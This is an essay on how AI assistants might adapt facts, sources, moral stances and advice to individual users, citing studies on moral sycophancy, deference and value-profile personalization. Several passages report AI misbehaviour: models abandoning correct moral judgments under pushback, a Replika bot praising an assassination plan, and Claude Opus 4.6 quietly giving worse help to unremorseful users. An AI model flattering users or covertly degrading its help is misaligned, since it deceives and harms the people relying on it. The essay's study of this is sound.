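Lei and colleagues set a cost for each question rather than for each user. AI judges compared questions in groups of four and picked those where failure would do the most and the least damage, and people checked a selection. A developer could personalize the rule by letting L depend on the user. With the same p, the assistant might then answer one person without a caveat and warn another that it isn't sure, as in the example of the host with the curry and his allergic friend.

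Current models don't make such decisions reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 percent of the answerable questions, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5. But it declined only 62 percent of the questions it should have declined, such as those with missing information or contradictory premises, while GPT-5 declined 80 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score was slightly lower. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made all four models that Lei and colleagues tested more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining the others.

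### Rival authorities

Assistants get most of their facts from sources that some users reject. OpenAI tells its models to rely on "reliable sources" for factual questions and to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when the evidence conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Neither instruction settles which sources are reliable.

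A history of cover-ups is a reason to give a health agency's claims less weight with every user, but people may disagree about what the agency's history is. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but most people can check an agency only through other sources, and someone who distrusts the agency may also distrust the journals that support it. The assistant can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed source, such as results from countries with rival governments. It can't resolve the disagreement by appointing a neutral judge, because people would disagree about the judge too.

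Authorities can also give opposite advice while agreeing on the facts. Suppose two agencies both accept a 10 percent risk, but one assumes that people stand to lose 5 times as much as the burden of a precaution, and the other assumes 50 times as much. The first will advise against the precaution and the second will recommend it. A user who sees only the recommendations may conclude that one agency has its science wrong. An assistant would be more useful if it explained that the agencies agree about the risk and said which agency's assumption is closer to the user's own situation.

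Other sources have an authority that doesn't come from being right about the world. Believers don't follow scripture for the accuracy of its predictions, and people who accept a court's ruling may still think the judge misread the evidence. An assistant can report accurately what scripture or the court requires, but whether to defer to it is partly a question of values.

### Splitting an answer into parts

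An assistant can deal with many mixed questions by separating three kinds of content. It asserts some claims itself, and these stay fixed for everyone. It attributes others to a source, as in "Catholic teaching forbids this." The attribution must be accurate whoever is asking, but the assistant doesn't vouch for the teaching. The rest of the answer depends on what the user values, such as how to weigh a small risk against an inconvenience. (Whether the assistant should ever take a moral side of its own is a separate question.)

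The table applies this method to four questions.

| Question | Fixed for everyone | Attributed to a source | May follow the user's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Must I fast for Ramadan while I'm pregnant?" | What doctors know about fasting in pregnancy | The rulings of each school of Islamic law | Which school to follow and how much risk to accept |
| "What does my birth chart mean for my career?" | Where the planets were, and the lack of good evidence that they affect careers | What astrologers take the positions to mean | Whether to use the chart for fun or reflection |
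| "Should my child have this disputed treatment?" | What the trials found and how reliable they are | What medical bodies recommend, and why | How to weigh possible relief against possible harm |
| "Was it a riot or a genocide?" | Who did what to whom, and how the law defines genocide | The conclusions of courts, governments and historians | Almost nothing |

### A religious duty

The schools of Islamic law generally let a pregnant woman postpone the fast if it might harm her or the baby. They disagree about whether she must feed the poor as well as make up the days later. If a pregnant user follows the Hanafi school, the assistant can tell her that Hanafi scholars require her only to make up the days. If she hasn't mentioned a school, it should explain the disagreement or ask which one she follows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite AI "Fatwa Engines" and "Digital Rabbis" as systems that reduce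 rich religious traditions to a single meaning.

A user's faith doesn't change the medical facts about fasting. An assistant shouldn't describe fasting as safer when the user is devout than when the user is secular, though it can help a devout user find a safe way to observe a fasting month such as Ramadan.

The method can't fully answer her question, because she probably wants to know what God requires of her, and an answer that begins "Hanafi scholars hold" states only what certain people believe. The assistant would have to endorse the religion to say what God requires. It also has to decide whose views to list. A reformist may want to see a recent reinterpretation that a traditionalist considers no part of Islam, and the assistant takes a position on who speaks for the faith whether it includes that view or omits it.

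### A birth chart

Even when it says "your Sun is in Aries", an assistant needs to name the astrological tradition it is using. For someone born on April 1, most Western astrologers would say Aries and most Indian astrologers would say Pisces, because they measure the zodiac from different starting points. The Sun's position that day is the same for both, and the assistant can state it as a fact.

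The assistant can explain the chart within astrology's premises, as it can explain what Mercury in retrograde means. Anthropic takes the same view of tarot cards but wants more care with alternative medicine, mainly because it could harm people.

An assistant can use inductive risk to decide when to mention a lack of evidence without being asked. It should do so when a user plans to resign because of a chart and could lose a year's income, but a user who reads the chart for amusement loses little if the assistant never mentions it.

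A user who sincerely believes in astrology is a difficult case. She knows the answer comes from astrology, so the assistant hasn't deceived her about what it is doing, but a reading that follows astrology's rules correctly may still strengthen her false belief. The assistant could add a disclaimer to every reading, but she has probably heard it before and may find it insulting. Splitting the answer keeps the assistant honest, but doesn't determine how often it should bring up whether astrology is true.

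### A contested treatment

*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay whose author discloses consulting income from Meta, uses gender-affirming medical care for minors as its example. An assistant that knows a user cares about trans inclusion might give the best case for this care and leave out both data suggesting that some treatments harm children and the stricter guidelines that several European countries have adopted. With a user who opposes the care, it could just as easily leave out evidence of benefit. Either omission could change a parent's decision, so parents on both sides should get the same account of the evidence.

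The essay recommends letting users openly choose a perspective, such as one based on LGBTQ+ rights or on conservative social values. The author's prototype gives a neutral answer first and then offers these perspectives. This fits the method well, as long as a perspective affects only how the answer weighs the outcomes and not which studies it mentions.

When medical bodies disagree about a treatment, the assistant should explain why as well as list who is for and who is against. Two bodies can read the same trials and disagree because one worries more about treating a child who would have been fine without treatment, and the other about leaving a child in distress. "The evidence is insufficient" may therefore be partly a judgment about which mistake is worse. When the bodies publish their reasons, the assistant can tell the parent how much of the disagreement is about the findings and how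 much is about which mistake is worse.

In the frost example, the person who made the decision also bore the loss, but here the parent decides and the child lives with the result. The assistant can tell every parent how often a treatment reduces fertility, if researchers know. But a parent and a teenager may disagree about how bad that would be, so advice that follows the parent's values may go against the child's. The method separates values from facts, but it doesn't determine whose values should count or when the child's interests should override the parent's wishes.

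### Riot, massacre or genocide

In 1921, white mobs in Tulsa, Oklahoma, killed Black residents and burned down the Greenwood district. For decades people usually called this a race riot, but many now call it a massacre. Suppose a user asks whether it was a riot or a genocide.

"Riot" suggests general disorder without clear attackers and victims, though it may sound neutral. The assistant can tell every user that this is misleading, because who burned whose houses doesn't depend on the user's values.

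The legal definition of "genocide", set out in the 1948 United Nations convention, covers killing and certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Courts have taken "in part" to mean a substantial part, without setting a number. The assistant can explain the definition, describe the evidence about the attackers' intentions and attribute any verdicts to the lawyers or historians who reached them. If it thinks the definition probably does or doesn't apply, it should express the same confidence to everyone.

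Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should avoid taking a stance on most moral questions but state clearly that genocide is wrong, so a model that calls an event a genocide has more or less committed itself to condemning it. If the model decided whether to use that word based on the user, it would be adapting its moral stance while appearing only to classify an event. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also warn that groups may stop understanding each other if models systematically give them different meanings for the same word.

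Users can still choose which word to use, and the assistant can help one of them write a speech that calls Tulsa a genocide. But some disagreements are about the definition of genocide rather than about Tulsa. The convention leaves out political groups, for example, and some people think this makes it too narrow. They may agree with its defenders about every killing and every motive and still disagree about what the word should cover, partly because of the condemnation it carries. The assistant can explain that dispute, but more evidence about the event wouldn't settle it.

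## Moral stance: advising by a user's values and agreeing with them

Two people can agree on all the facts and definitions and still disagree about what is right. An assistant can respond to a user's moral views by basing its advice on them, arguing for them on request, claiming to share them, or judging the user's conduct. Reasons that justify one of these responses often don't justify the others.

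Suppose a woman planning a family dinner asks whether to serve chicken or beef. She worries about animal suffering but doesn't think killing animals is wrong in itself. The assistant can tell her that beef probably fits her values better, because one steer yields as much meat as a hundred or so chickens, and most chickens live in crowded sheds. If her main worry were the climate, it should recommend chicken, because beef causes several times the emissions. The assistant uses the same facts in both answers and doesn't say whether eating meat is wrong. It can advise her without sharing her values, just as a caterer who isn't Jewish can tell customers which dishes are kosher.

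Her brother, who is preparing for a debate, asks for the strongest case that eating meat is perfectly moral. The assistant can write it because he knows he asked for only one side.

It would be different if the assistant told the brother "I agree, there's nothing wrong with eating meat" and a vegan cousin "I agree, it's indefensible." Each would seem to get a second opinion but would only hear their own repeated. The caterer doesn't have to keep kosher to give good advice, but she would be lying if she told her Jewish customers that she did.

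Then the cousin admits that she ate bacon at a wedding. The assistant could call this a lapse by her own standards, which is still close to advice. If it tells her she did nothing wrong, it comforts her by contradicting her ethics. She may only want a recipe for the next wedding, and telling her she should be ashamed would go well beyond agreeing with her about meat.

### Three policies

An assistant could profess the same moral views to everyone. The best argument for this is honesty, since the assistant could then mean what it said to both the brother and the cousin. Users would also get a second opinion that might surprise them. But a few companies would then choose the moral views that a large part of the world hears. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, warn of a political backlash if an AI's character encodes, or seems to encode, the values of a single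 company, ideology or country.

Some users would also distrust whichever view the company chose. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, especially when the advice was utilitarian, meaning based on an act's total effect on everyone's welfare. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports a 2025 finding by Myers and Everett that people distrust utilitarian AI advisers.

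A company could instead have its assistant take no stance on contested questions, which is roughly what OpenAI instructs its models to do. This leaves moral conclusions to the people who have to live by them, and keeps one product from shifting the opinions of millions. However, deciding which questions count as contested is partly a moral judgment.

Reticence is also hard to keep up in ordinary conversation. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) told six models about users' plans and recorded whether they responded with praise, criticism or neither. When the plans involved supporting or opposing a news source, most models took sides more than 70 percent of the time, though Claude 3 Sonnet did so only 35 percent of the time. On everyday moral choices, the models' praise closely matched human ratings of the same acts, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.81. Peterson suggests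 a trade-off, because a model can't show that it shares ordinary moral standards without praising and criticizing people. These models are long out of date, but any assistant that says "That's great!" to some plans and not others faces the same trade-off.

Under the remaining policy, the assistant adopts each user's moral stance. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, gives the best arguments for something like it. People have little reason to pick a Calvinist or utilitarian adviser unless they already lean that way. Choices about a career or a dying parent's care depend on the person's history, so general principles are of limited use. And an adviser with a fixed creed will keep arguing for it just as hard, however much the user changes.

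But Lang's adviser would tell users only what they would tell themselves if they were more like the people they want to be, never what is right or wrong. These arguments therefore support basing advice on a user's values, which an assistant with fixed views, or with none, could also do. They give it no reason to claim that it shares those values. The best case for claiming to share them is probably a character that the user has knowingly chosen, such as the Catholic chatbot Father Justin, which Lang mentions, because the user then knows that the faith comes with the role.

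Current assistants don't follow any of these policies consistently. GPT-5.5 leaned toward the user's side on abortion in Timoneda's audit, although the script never asked it to. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) asked models for moral judgments about images and then disagreed without giving new evidence. Open-source models averaged 34 to 43 percent on the study's measure of giving in, and proprietary models 7 to 16 percent. Models gave up judgments the researchers considered right more often than they corrected wrong ones.

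Models don't simply mirror the user, though. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether eight models change their minds the way people do, using dilemmas with no correct answer. People tend to accept views close to their own, defend positions they have already taken, and give in to a unanimous group but hold out if they have even one ally. The models broadly behaved the same way.

### Whether moral views are like facts

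One defense of agreeing with everybody is that moral views can't be checked the way facts can. No measurement could show that eating meat is wrong, so an assistant that agrees with both the brother and the cousin hasn't told either of them anything false.

This seems to depend on what moral claims are. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If so, the brother and the cousin can't both have been told the truth, and the consistency rule for facts applies to morality too. But we can't tell from realism alone which of them is right, so a realist could still want the assistant to take no stance.

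Relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to some standard, often a culture's. The word "wrong" could then refer to different things in different conversations, as "your child" does. But the brother and the cousin come from the same family, so their culture's standards would presumably give them the same answer. A relativist could justify agreeing with both only by holding that each person's opinion makes an act right or wrong for that person, which is a much more radical view. Even then, "I agree" would misdescribe the assistant's own standards.

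Emotivists hold that moral statements express feelings and don't describe anything. On this view, an assistant that condemned eating meat to one relative and approved of it to the other would have said nothing false, but it would have been insincere with at least one of them.

None of these theories makes it honest to agree with both relatives. They also don't affect the advice about dinner, because "if you mainly care about suffering, choose beef" can be good advice whether or not morality is objective.

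Moral views do differ from most facts in how much evidence a user's word provides. The cousin's word is strong evidence that she cares about animals, much like a patient's report of ringing in her ears, but it is much weaker evidence that eating meat is wrong, because many thoughtful people say the opposite just as firmly. An assistant can therefore rely on what she says about her values without becoming any surer that she is right. She is also entitled to decide what she eats, whereas nobody is entitled to decide whether a vaccine is safe.

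John Rawls gave a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on any of these theories. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that free people who reason in good faith will keep disagreeing about religion and ethics, partly because the evidence is complex and their life experiences differ. He called this reasonable pluralism and concluded that a state shouldn't base its fundamental laws on a doctrine that reasonable citizens could reject.

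An assistant isn't a state, and Rawls allowed churches and universities to teach their own doctrines. His argument would apply more strongly if people had to use one particular assistant at school or to claim benefits. But it doesn't support an assistant agreeing with every user, because a government that told Catholics it was Catholic and Muslims it was Muslim would not be neutral.

### The artificial moral advisor

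The idea of software that reasons from its user's values is older than ChatGPT. *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), starts from the observation that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information. For example, a shopper who wants eggs from free-range hens may rely on the picture on the carton.

The advisor would work much like a restaurant app. The user enters practical or moral criteria, for example that the restaurant is close, is cheap and serves no meat from intensive farms. The software collects information about nearby restaurants, compares it with the criteria, and recommends the best match or ranks several. Users who can't state their principles would answer questions about particular cases, and the software would infer rules from their answers and store them. Others could choose a ready-made version,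 such as one that a Catholic expert had programmed with Catholic doctrine.

The plan adapts a theory by Roderick Firth, who proposed in 1952 that a moral statement is about how an ideal observer would react. Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, can picture them all at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. The advisor would also be unemotional and consistent, and impartial unless told otherwise, but it would take its principles from the user. "You ought to go to that restaurant" would be short for "if you want to reduce animal suffering, you ought to go to that restaurant," so the advisor would be answering within stated premises.

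Such advice can still change a user's mind. Someone who enters utilitarian principles might learn that they require her to give most of her income to charity. She might then give more than she had planned, settle on a third of her income instead of half, or decide she isn't a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu consider this a strength because it makes people compare their principles with their judgments about particular cases and adjust whichever seems less convincing.

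The advisor would serve a selfish or cruel user as well as any other, so Giubilini and Savulescu would add "moral filters", chosen with help from a pool of moral experts, to block advice on killing or stealing, for example. They point out that liberal societies already enforce such rules on people who reject them, for the practical reason that people have to live together. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that killing or stealing is occasionally justified, as when someone steals food to save a starving person, and say users should know that the advisor is unreliable in such cases.

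They are not relativists themselves. They see an adviser based on the user's principles as a first step toward a more objective one, which might suggest what admired moral leaders had done and become "perhaps even persuader" as well as adviser. But once the software tries to change the user's principles, somebody else has to decide how they should change, and its makers can no longer defend it by saying that it only helps people live by their own values.

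People seem more comfortable with AI in the narrower role. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants were more willing to have an AI check that others followed moral rules than to have it make moral decisions. For making decisions, 52 percent gave reasons such as the emotion and complexity of moral situations, compared with 33 percent for checking compliance.

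### When the user's values change

An advisor that stores a user's principles could hold her to values she has outgrown, a difficulty Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. The advisor can "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with, which could block moral growth, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she says now, which would make it easy for her to make excuses for herself.

Lang imagines an advisor that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian is staying with a family who offer her a meat dish, and she asks the advisor whether to eat it. The advisor reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that this isn't who she is. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed her mind. She may also still believe that eating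 meat is wrong but be looking for a way out, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will.

Despite this problem, Lang favors personalized advisers and thinks they can solve it by talking with the user, which he calls co-reasoning. The adviser asks what changed and whether the user has met similar demands before. If she says that she never held the value, the adviser's picture of her was probably wrong, and if she says that she no longer holds it, she has probably changed. A sudden, large and unexplained change needs more support than a small one. She has to prove only that her new values are her own, not that they are better. If the answer remains unclear, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits for more evidence.

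An adviser that asks users to explain changes in their values is more open to growth than one with a fixed creed, but it still favors their old values, which they can keep without explanation. Someone who is slowly losing her faith may have no explanation for months, and the adviser would keep applying her old creed all that time. It could instead work out its advice under both her old and new values and show her where the advice differs.

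Lang also recognizes that the advisor could shape the values it is meant to describe. If a user trusts its account of her values more than her own, she may adopt values it wrongly attributed to her. Co-reasoning reduces this risk only if she argues back. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes similar calls for advisors that help people reflect and don't act as moral authorities, because values change with experience and culture.

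### Slavery and other grave wrongs

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. Lang mentions the story because Huck acts on a value he doesn't yet understand or endorse. An advisor that reasoned strictly from Huck's stated principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

An assistant can explain to a history student how slaveholders defended slavery, and can write a slaveholder's speech for a play. It should not tell any user that it agrees with slaveholders, and if the question comes up, it should say that slavery is wrong, whatever the user thinks.

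An assistant should rely most on a user's values when the decision mainly affects the user. It shouldn't base its advice on a slaveholder's values. Suppose an employer sees nothing wrong with keeping his maid's passport and asks how to stop her from leaving. The assistant should refuse, because the advice would harm her and she never agreed to live by his principles. Many vegans would raise the same objection to helping a user plan a roast chicken dinner, since the chickens didn't agree to anything either. An assistant that helps plan the dinner has taken a side on whether animals count in the way the maid does.

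Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism doesn't cover the employer's views. It applies only to doctrines that reasonable people could hold, and Rawls treated the rejection of slavery as a settled conviction that any theory of justice has to fit.

It is harder to say in general which values an assistant should refuse to work with. Lang suggests excluding those that fall well outside what people currently debate. In Virginia in 1750, that rule would have allowed a slaveholder's values and might have excluded an abolitionist's. Excluding values for a reason, such as that nobody may own another person, is safer than relying on current opinion, because people can criticize the reason and apply it to cases nobody has debated yet.

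Lang also hopes an advisor's questions will weaken bad values more often than they strengthen them. That may be true of people who hold such values without much thought, but the questions could help a committed eugenicist develop better arguments.

### Fitting advice to a value profile

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested how well a model can fit its advice to a person's values. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for others. A representative sample of 959 Americans completed a 57-item questionnaire, rating how much they resembled the people it described. From the resulting profiles, the researchers chose 152 that differed from one another as much as possible.

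They also had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. In a sample of 10,000 real chatbot requests, a quarter of those asking for personal advice contained such a conflict.

For each request, a classifier gives every value v a relevance score r of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by u, the value's importance to the user compared with that user's own average:

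$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

The model then bases its answer on the two values with the highest scores. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad while her father's health is failing. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Value | Importance to her (u) | Relevance (r) | Score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Caring for family | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Independence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
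| Tradition | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The prompt would tell the model to emphasize achievement and caring for family, and to give little weight to tradition.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared this with other methods, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They measured how closely the order of values expressed in an answer matched the order in the user's profile, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A second score rated the reasoning from 1 to 5. Language models did the scoring.

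| Method | Match with the user's values | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, plus changes to the model's internal activity | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values, plus extra weights trained for each value | 0.52 | 3.41 |

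Giving the model the user's demographics made almost no difference, so an assistant that guesses people's values from their age or political party will probably guess badly. Giving the model a few relevant values also worked better than giving it the whole profile.

All the methods did worst with self-enhancement values, which concern power, status, achievement and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that training has made models cautious and inclined to help others, which works against advising users to put their own status first. The scoring model may share those tendencies, since it gave lower reasoning scores to answers that expressed personal ambitions, even when only the prompt had changed. Repeating the test on models that haven't yet been trained on human ratings would help test the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, assistants' advice will fit an ambitious user's values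 less well than a self-sacrificing user's.

Readers noticed much less change than the table suggests. When 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed the selected values, the prompt raised their average rating from 4.44 to 4.62 out of 6. They didn't rate the two stronger methods this way. The measure may also miss the difference between advising by a value and endorsing it, because "since achievement matters to you, take the job" and "achievement matters most in life" could both score highly.

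### Moral deference

People may accept advice based on their own values without much thought, even though it is supposed to leave the conclusion to them. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it. Deferring to a physicist about states of matter is normal, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor said so. Critics say that a person who does this doesn't understand why the view is right and won't be able to apply it to new cases. Others find such deference inauthentic.

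*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three UK experiments on how far people follow such advice. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then learns it could sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the seller should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Those who got selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who got altruistic advice. Labeling the advice as coming from ChatGPT or from a human with a doctorate in philosophy made no significant difference, although people rated the human as more reliable.

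In the second study, 490 people first chatted with an assistant that gave either sensible or absurd advice. The absurd assistant told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated it much lower than the sensible one, but when it later gave ordinary advice about a dilemma, they followed that advice about as much as people followed the sensible assistant's.

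The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons the assistant gave. The assistant always recommended the selfish option, accompanied by good reasons, a neutral summary of the dilemma, or nonsense about laptops becoming sentient. With only the neutral summary, the recommendation made people about 7 points more selfish, and good reasons did not work significantly better. Good reasons may have had a small extra effect that the experiment couldn't detect, but most of the influence came from the recommendation itself. The nonsense made people about 7 points more altruistic. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether moral advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

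Other evidence is mixed. Landes and colleagues cite an independent experiment on a life-and-death dilemma in which adding reasons didn't make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, AI recommendations with reasons influenced moral judgments about as much as pressure from other people did, and recommendations without reasons had less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when they had real incentives. People may therefore change a stated opinion more readily than a decision with $100 at stake.

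Even if users defer to an assistant only modestly, it has reason to be careful about professing moral views. Taking the same stance with everyone would push many people in the same direction, while adopting each user's stance would make everyone surer of what they already thought. Explaining its reasons may not help much if people respond mainly to the recommendation. Asking for the user's own judgment before giving a view would probably work better.

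### Judging the user

Assistants often judge what people say they have done or plan to do, even when people haven't asked them to. Peterson recounts that a man told a Replika chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied "that's wise." The man later broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow. No policy on moral stance could justify the chatbot's reply, though the exchange doesn't show that it influenced him.

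Models' more ordinary moral verdicts are often too kind. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how models judged the same conduct when assessing it independently and when replying to the person responsible. In every model tested, the replies differed significantly from the independent judgments and tended to be more agreeable or noncommittal. A model's verdict can therefore change with its audience even if its principles stay the same. An experiment in *Science* found that this kind of affirmation can make people less willing to apologize.

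An assistant can also judge a user without saying so, by giving worse help. A former trial lawyer tested for this informally with Claude Opus 4.6. In five chats, the user said that he had been sentenced to 18 months for seriously assaulting his wife, and showed a different degree of remorse in each. He then asked for a letter saying that he couldn't attend court because of a dental appointment. A good lawyer would advise against sending it, since a court is unlikely to accept the excuse and could have him arrested if he stayed away.

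Claude gave all five versions of the man the basic warning. It was warm with the most remorseful one, explained what would count as a good excuse, and declined to write the letter. Its tone was more distant the less remorse a version showed. It wrote the letter for the two who showed no remorse, and the letter for the least remorseful was short and poor.

There was only one chat for each degree of remorse, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The pattern could mean that Claude was punishing the unremorseful men because it disapproved of them, or that it was being sycophantic because it inferred they wanted a letter and no lecture. Repeating each chat many times and adding a remorseful man who insisted on the letter would help separate these explanations.

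Under the "cab rank rule," English barristers must generally accept any client whose case they are competent and free to take, however unpleasant the client is. An assistant that followed a similar rule could still take a user's lack of remorse into account, because it affects what advice he needs. For example, a judge is likely to have less patience with an unremorseful defendant who misses his court date, so he needs a warning about missing it more than a remorseful defendant does.

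## User autonomy: what is asked for and what is inferred

An English barrister who takes on an unpleasant client still works for that client. Some people think an assistant should work for its user in the same way, even if he wants it to share his facts and his morals. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Adults may choose where they get their information and advice.
2. An assistant is a tool, and a tool should serve the person using it.
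3. A developer whose assistant refuses to adapt imposes its own outlook on users.
4. So an assistant should adapt whatever its user wants, including factual claims and moral verdicts.

### Choosing where to get information

Adults can subscribe to a socialist magazine, hire a Catholic counselor or read only horoscopes, but their right to choose a source doesn't include a right to decide its content. Someone who dislikes a magazine's article on vaccines can cancel his subscription, but he can't demand that the editors print a different article for him.

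Adapting to a user can be more paternalistic than refusing to adapt, even though a user may feel that an assistant is treating him like a child when it won't agree with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, people act paternalistically when they interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because they think it will do that person good. An assistant that declines to say that the measles vaccine causes autism doesn't clearly do this, since the user can look elsewhere and the developer may simply not want its product to say false things. An assistant that hides the vaccine's risk of seizures to spare an anxious parent comes much closer, because withholding information that a person has a right to have is one of the encyclopedia's clear cases of interference.

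In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic attack on paternalism. The first is that people usually do better when they choose for themselves, which creates a presumption against interfering with them but not an absolute ban. The second is that free choice is valuable in itself. Mill wrote that a man's way of living is best "because it is his own mode." This is a good reason to let people choose their own careers, diets and religions, but not to confirm their beliefs about vaccines, because holding a belief doesn't make it more accurate.

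Many people who dislike paternalism treat mistakes about facts differently from unusual values. The encyclopedia describes a "weak" paternalist, who would restrain a man about to jump out of a window if he thinks he will float to the ground, but not if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. The man who expects to float would defeat his own aims by jumping. An assistant that tells him he will fall interferes with him much less than someone who grabs his arm.

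### Serving the user

An assistant answering a factual question serves its user by being right. Similarly, the parent of a feverish child can set a thermometer to Celsius or Fahrenheit and turn off the beep, but a thermometer that displayed the temperature she hoped for would be useless to her. The user's preferences matter far more when the assistant writes a wedding speech.

People's wishes can also conflict. Suppose a woman has written "tell me when I'm being unfair" in her custom instructions, but after a quarrel with her sister she wants the assistant to agree with her. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. According to a Pomona College page on Frankfurt, the addict's will isn't free because it isn't the will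 he wants to have. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers have adopted his account as a model of autonomy. That model suggests the assistant should follow the woman's standing instruction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a serious objection. Manipulation or oppression can distort people's considered wishes as easily as their impulses, and if a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to approve it, there is no obvious place to stop. The woman may think she is unfair only because her sister has told her so for years.

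An assistant can't settle this, but it can ask, "You wanted me to tell you when you're being unfair. Do you want that tonight?" Asking fits Gerald Dworkin's later view of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he stopped requiring autonomous people to identify with their desires and instead required, among other things, that they be able to ask whether they do. A user can't ask this about a preference if she doesn't know it is shaping the answers she gets.

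People's political preferences can conflict too. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* reports research in which Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. An assistant that guessed a user's party and answered accordingly would often give her an answer she liked less than a neutral one.

### The developer's outlook

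The complaint that developers impose their outlook is partly right. Somebody has to choose an assistant's default behavior, just as a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, and users have good reason to resent a company that presses its own moral views on them. But a developer can avoid this without having the assistant agree with everyone, since the assistant can base its advice on the user's values or set out several positions. An assistant also doesn't impose its developer's outlook by reporting facts accurately.

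Adapting to users also gives the developer more to decide. The developer has to choose what counts as a conservative answer, which remarks suggest that a user is conservative, and how much the answer should change as a result. The essay suggests that political groups could help write the perspectives users choose from, or that outside groups could offer their own in a marketplace. Either would reduce the developer's influence, though the developer would still choose its partners or decide how to rank the perspectives in the marketplace.

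The autonomy argument therefore supports a good deal of personalization, including style, advice based on the user's values and one-sided arguments on request. It doesn't show that an assistant should assert whatever its user believes.

### Respecting a wish and respecting a reasoner

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, imagines parents who urge their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli after she has told them to stop. Darwall's main objection is that they fail to recognize her authority to make her own choices, even if they are right that the broccoli would do her good. An assistant that keeps lecturing a user about eating meat after she has made up her mind is disrespectful in the same way.

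Suppose the daughter has read that broccoli causes cancer and asks her parents whether it's true. If they say yes to please her, they respect her wish to hear agreement but not her ability to reason. Darwall's objection is about choices, but it seems to apply to beliefs too, because the parents have decided on her behalf that she is better off without the truth. To respect her as a reasoner, they would tell her what they know and let her decide whether to eat broccoli.

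These two kinds of respect correspond to freedom of choice and epistemic autonomy, which is the ability to form and revise beliefs by one's own reasoning from adequate evidence. A user who can choose among 20 chatbot personas has plenty of choice, but if all 20 repeat her own beliefs about vaccines, she gains no evidence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes autonomy as also including the capacity to revise one's basic desires and values when there is reason to. A user who never hears such reasons will find it hard to exercise that capacity.

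### One answer, three ways of getting it

Suppose a woman asks whether her city should cap rents, and the assistant answers from a socialist perspective. It argues that housing is a need first and an investment second, and it puts tenants' security ahead of landlords' profits. It also mentions that caps can discourage building, so it leaves out no important fact.

She could get exactly this text because she asked for a socialist reading, because she chose a socialist perspective in her settings seven months ago, or because the system remembered her chats about union meetings and adapted without telling her.

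| Why she got this answer | What she knows | What can go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asked for it just now | That she is reading one side | Someone she forwards it to may not know this | A label in the text |
| She chose a setting months ago | Perhaps nothing, if she has forgotten | She may not have meant it for this topic | A reminder, with a way to switch it off |
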